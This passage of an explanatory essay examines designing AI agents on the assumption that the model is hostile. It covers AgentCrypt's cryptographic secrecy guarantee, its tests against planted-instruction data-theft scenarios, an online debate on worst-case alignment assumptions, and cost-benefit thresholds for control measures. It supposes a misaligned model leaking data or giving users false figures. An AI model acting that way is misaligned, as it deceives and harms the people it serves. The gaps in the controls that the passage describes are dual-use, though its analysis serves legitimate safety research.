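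Karthikeyan and colleagues prove their guarantee against what cryptographers call a semi-malicious adversary. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and in the proof the adversary picks the random numbers, so it can in effect dictate whatever the model writes. The adversary can't tamper with the wrapper, the ordinary program that fetches, checks and encrypts the data. The researchers say they couldn't protect an agent whose wrapper was also corrupt, since the agent has access to the whole database. Rescorla similarly advises treating the model as maximally malicious and limiting its tools, but Karthikeyan and colleagues also prove what their limits achieve.

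In AgentCrypt the assumed AI adversary also has the cryptographers' own limit on ability. It can write anything, but it can't break the encryption.

In tests on 914 scenarios, AgentCrypt kept private data private every time, while the agents completed the task correctly in about 84 per cent. The rate was about 63 per cent in the 338 scenarios that Karthikeyan and colleagues class as attacks. Twelve of these copied real incidents in which attackers had used planted instructions to steal data. The agents failed all twelve tasks, but no data leaked.

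The guarantee covers only secrecy, so a hostile model inside AgentCrypt could still give Alice false figures. Castro and Liskov's system stops wrong answers but not leaks. AgentCrypt also depends on someone labelling the private data correctly beforehand, although it stops with an error if a label is missing.

### Whether any design can meet the assumption

Shlegeris's essay on worst-case thinking prompted an exchange about whether such assumptions leave AI researchers with a problem they can solve. One commenter wrote that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic cases, much as Shannon had found with ciphers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, replied that this depends on the field, and that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does better than any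 other when averaged over every possible problem. A designer can assume the worst about only some feature of the world, and has to choose which.

Another commenter thought it depended on the goal. A learner can't guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but it can guarantee low regret, meaning it does nearly as well as some standard of comparison. Buhl and colleagues' formula is a guarantee of this type, with an aligned system as the standard. The commenter hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner would be a similarly reasonable goal, though whether anyone could achieve it remained to be seen.

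Someone else objected that worst-case problems are too easy, because no method beats brute-force search in the worst case. The reply was that people want an *acceptable* solution, and the best worst-case solution is usually unacceptably bad.

More broadly, Steinhardt thought that most worst-case assumptions make the alignment problem "entirely impossible". Steinhardt, who had written a doctoral thesis on such assumptions, didn't reject all of them but was more optimistic about assumptions based on evidence from real systems. One example of a worst-case goal was a project by Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, to make a language model reliable against every input an attacker might try. Steinhardt expected this to be impossible with the techniques of the time, and thought that defending against even a fairly restricted attacker would make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.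 Steinhardt still supported the project because researchers would learn something from the attempt.

Powell's formula for fault-tolerant computers leads to much the same conclusion, that a broader assumption helps only if someone can build a system that works under it. The formula multiplies the probability that an assumption holds by the probability that the design works if it does. The assumption that an AI system may do anything is certain to hold, but if the best available design for such a system works only half the time, the overall reliability is 50 per cent. A designer who also assumes that the wrapper is sound, and is 99 per cent sure of it, might have a design that works 99.9 per cent of the time under that assumption, which gives an overall reliability of about 98.9 per cent.

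AgentCrypt and Buhl and colleagues' debate safety case both make the problem solvable by lowering the requirements. AgentCrypt offers no guarantee of correct answers, and the debate safety case excludes high-stakes settings. Neither helps much when a company wants to base an important decision on an AI system's advice that nobody there can check.

### What it costs to treat a useful system as hostile

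Cryptographers rarely face this choice because they want nothing from the enemy. In the example with eight types of cipher, assuming that the enemy knows the type means losing 3 bits, about 2 per cent of a 128-bit key, and senders don't notice.

A company runs an AI system for the work it produces, but if the company assumes that the system is hostile, it can use only work that it can check or that couldn't do much harm if wrong. The other burdens are also larger than a few bits. deVadoss and Artzt's design needs four times the computing power to survive one faulty module. Buhl and colleagues' research agent has no internet connection, and each reset wipes whatever it has stored in the data centre. Some precautions are much less burdensome, such as removing a permission that an agent never uses.

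The cost determines whether a designer can ignore how likely misalignment is. Suppose that a misaligned system would cause a loss of £50 million, and that a set of controls would prevent 90 per cent of it. The controls are worth having if

P(misaligned) × 0.9 × £50 million > cost of the controls

If the controls cost £10,000, they are worth having whenever the chance of misalignment is above about 1 in 4,500. Few people who worry about misalignment would put the chance lower than that, so the company can install the controls without settling how likely misalignment is. If the controls cost £1 million in lost work, the threshold rises to about 1 in 45. Experts disagree about whether the risk is above or below roughly that level, so the company can't decide without taking a side.
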